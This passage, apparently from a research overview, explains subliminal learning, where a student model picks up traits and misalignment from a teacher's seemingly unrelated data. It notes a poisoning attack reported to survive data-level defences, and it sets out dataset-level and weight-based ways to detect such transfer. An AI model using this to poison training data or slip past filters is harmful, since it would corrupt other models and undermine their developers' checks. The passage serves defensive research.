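A trait can also pass between models through data that looks unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a "student" model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a "teacher" model that preferred owls. Misalignment can spread this way too. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student share a base model, so it probably doesn't explain Google DeepMind's results. Nature Asia notes that the mechanism is unclear and the traits tested were simple. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning.

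Attackers may be able to exploit this weakness of example-level filters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a poisoning attack that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

A test of a whole dataset can sometimes find a signal too weak to detect in single examples. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 for clean examples and 0.02 for examples from a suspect source. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would flag only about 1.05% of the suspect examples. But the average of 100,000 independent scores has a standard error of about 0.003, so the suspect source's average would be more than six standard errors above the clean average.

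*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the same base model on several datasets from one teacher, then looking for a change in the weights shared by the resulting models. This could reveal that the teacher is passing on a trait, but it wouldn't identify which examples to drop. The developer would have to reject everything from that teacher or have a different model write new answers.
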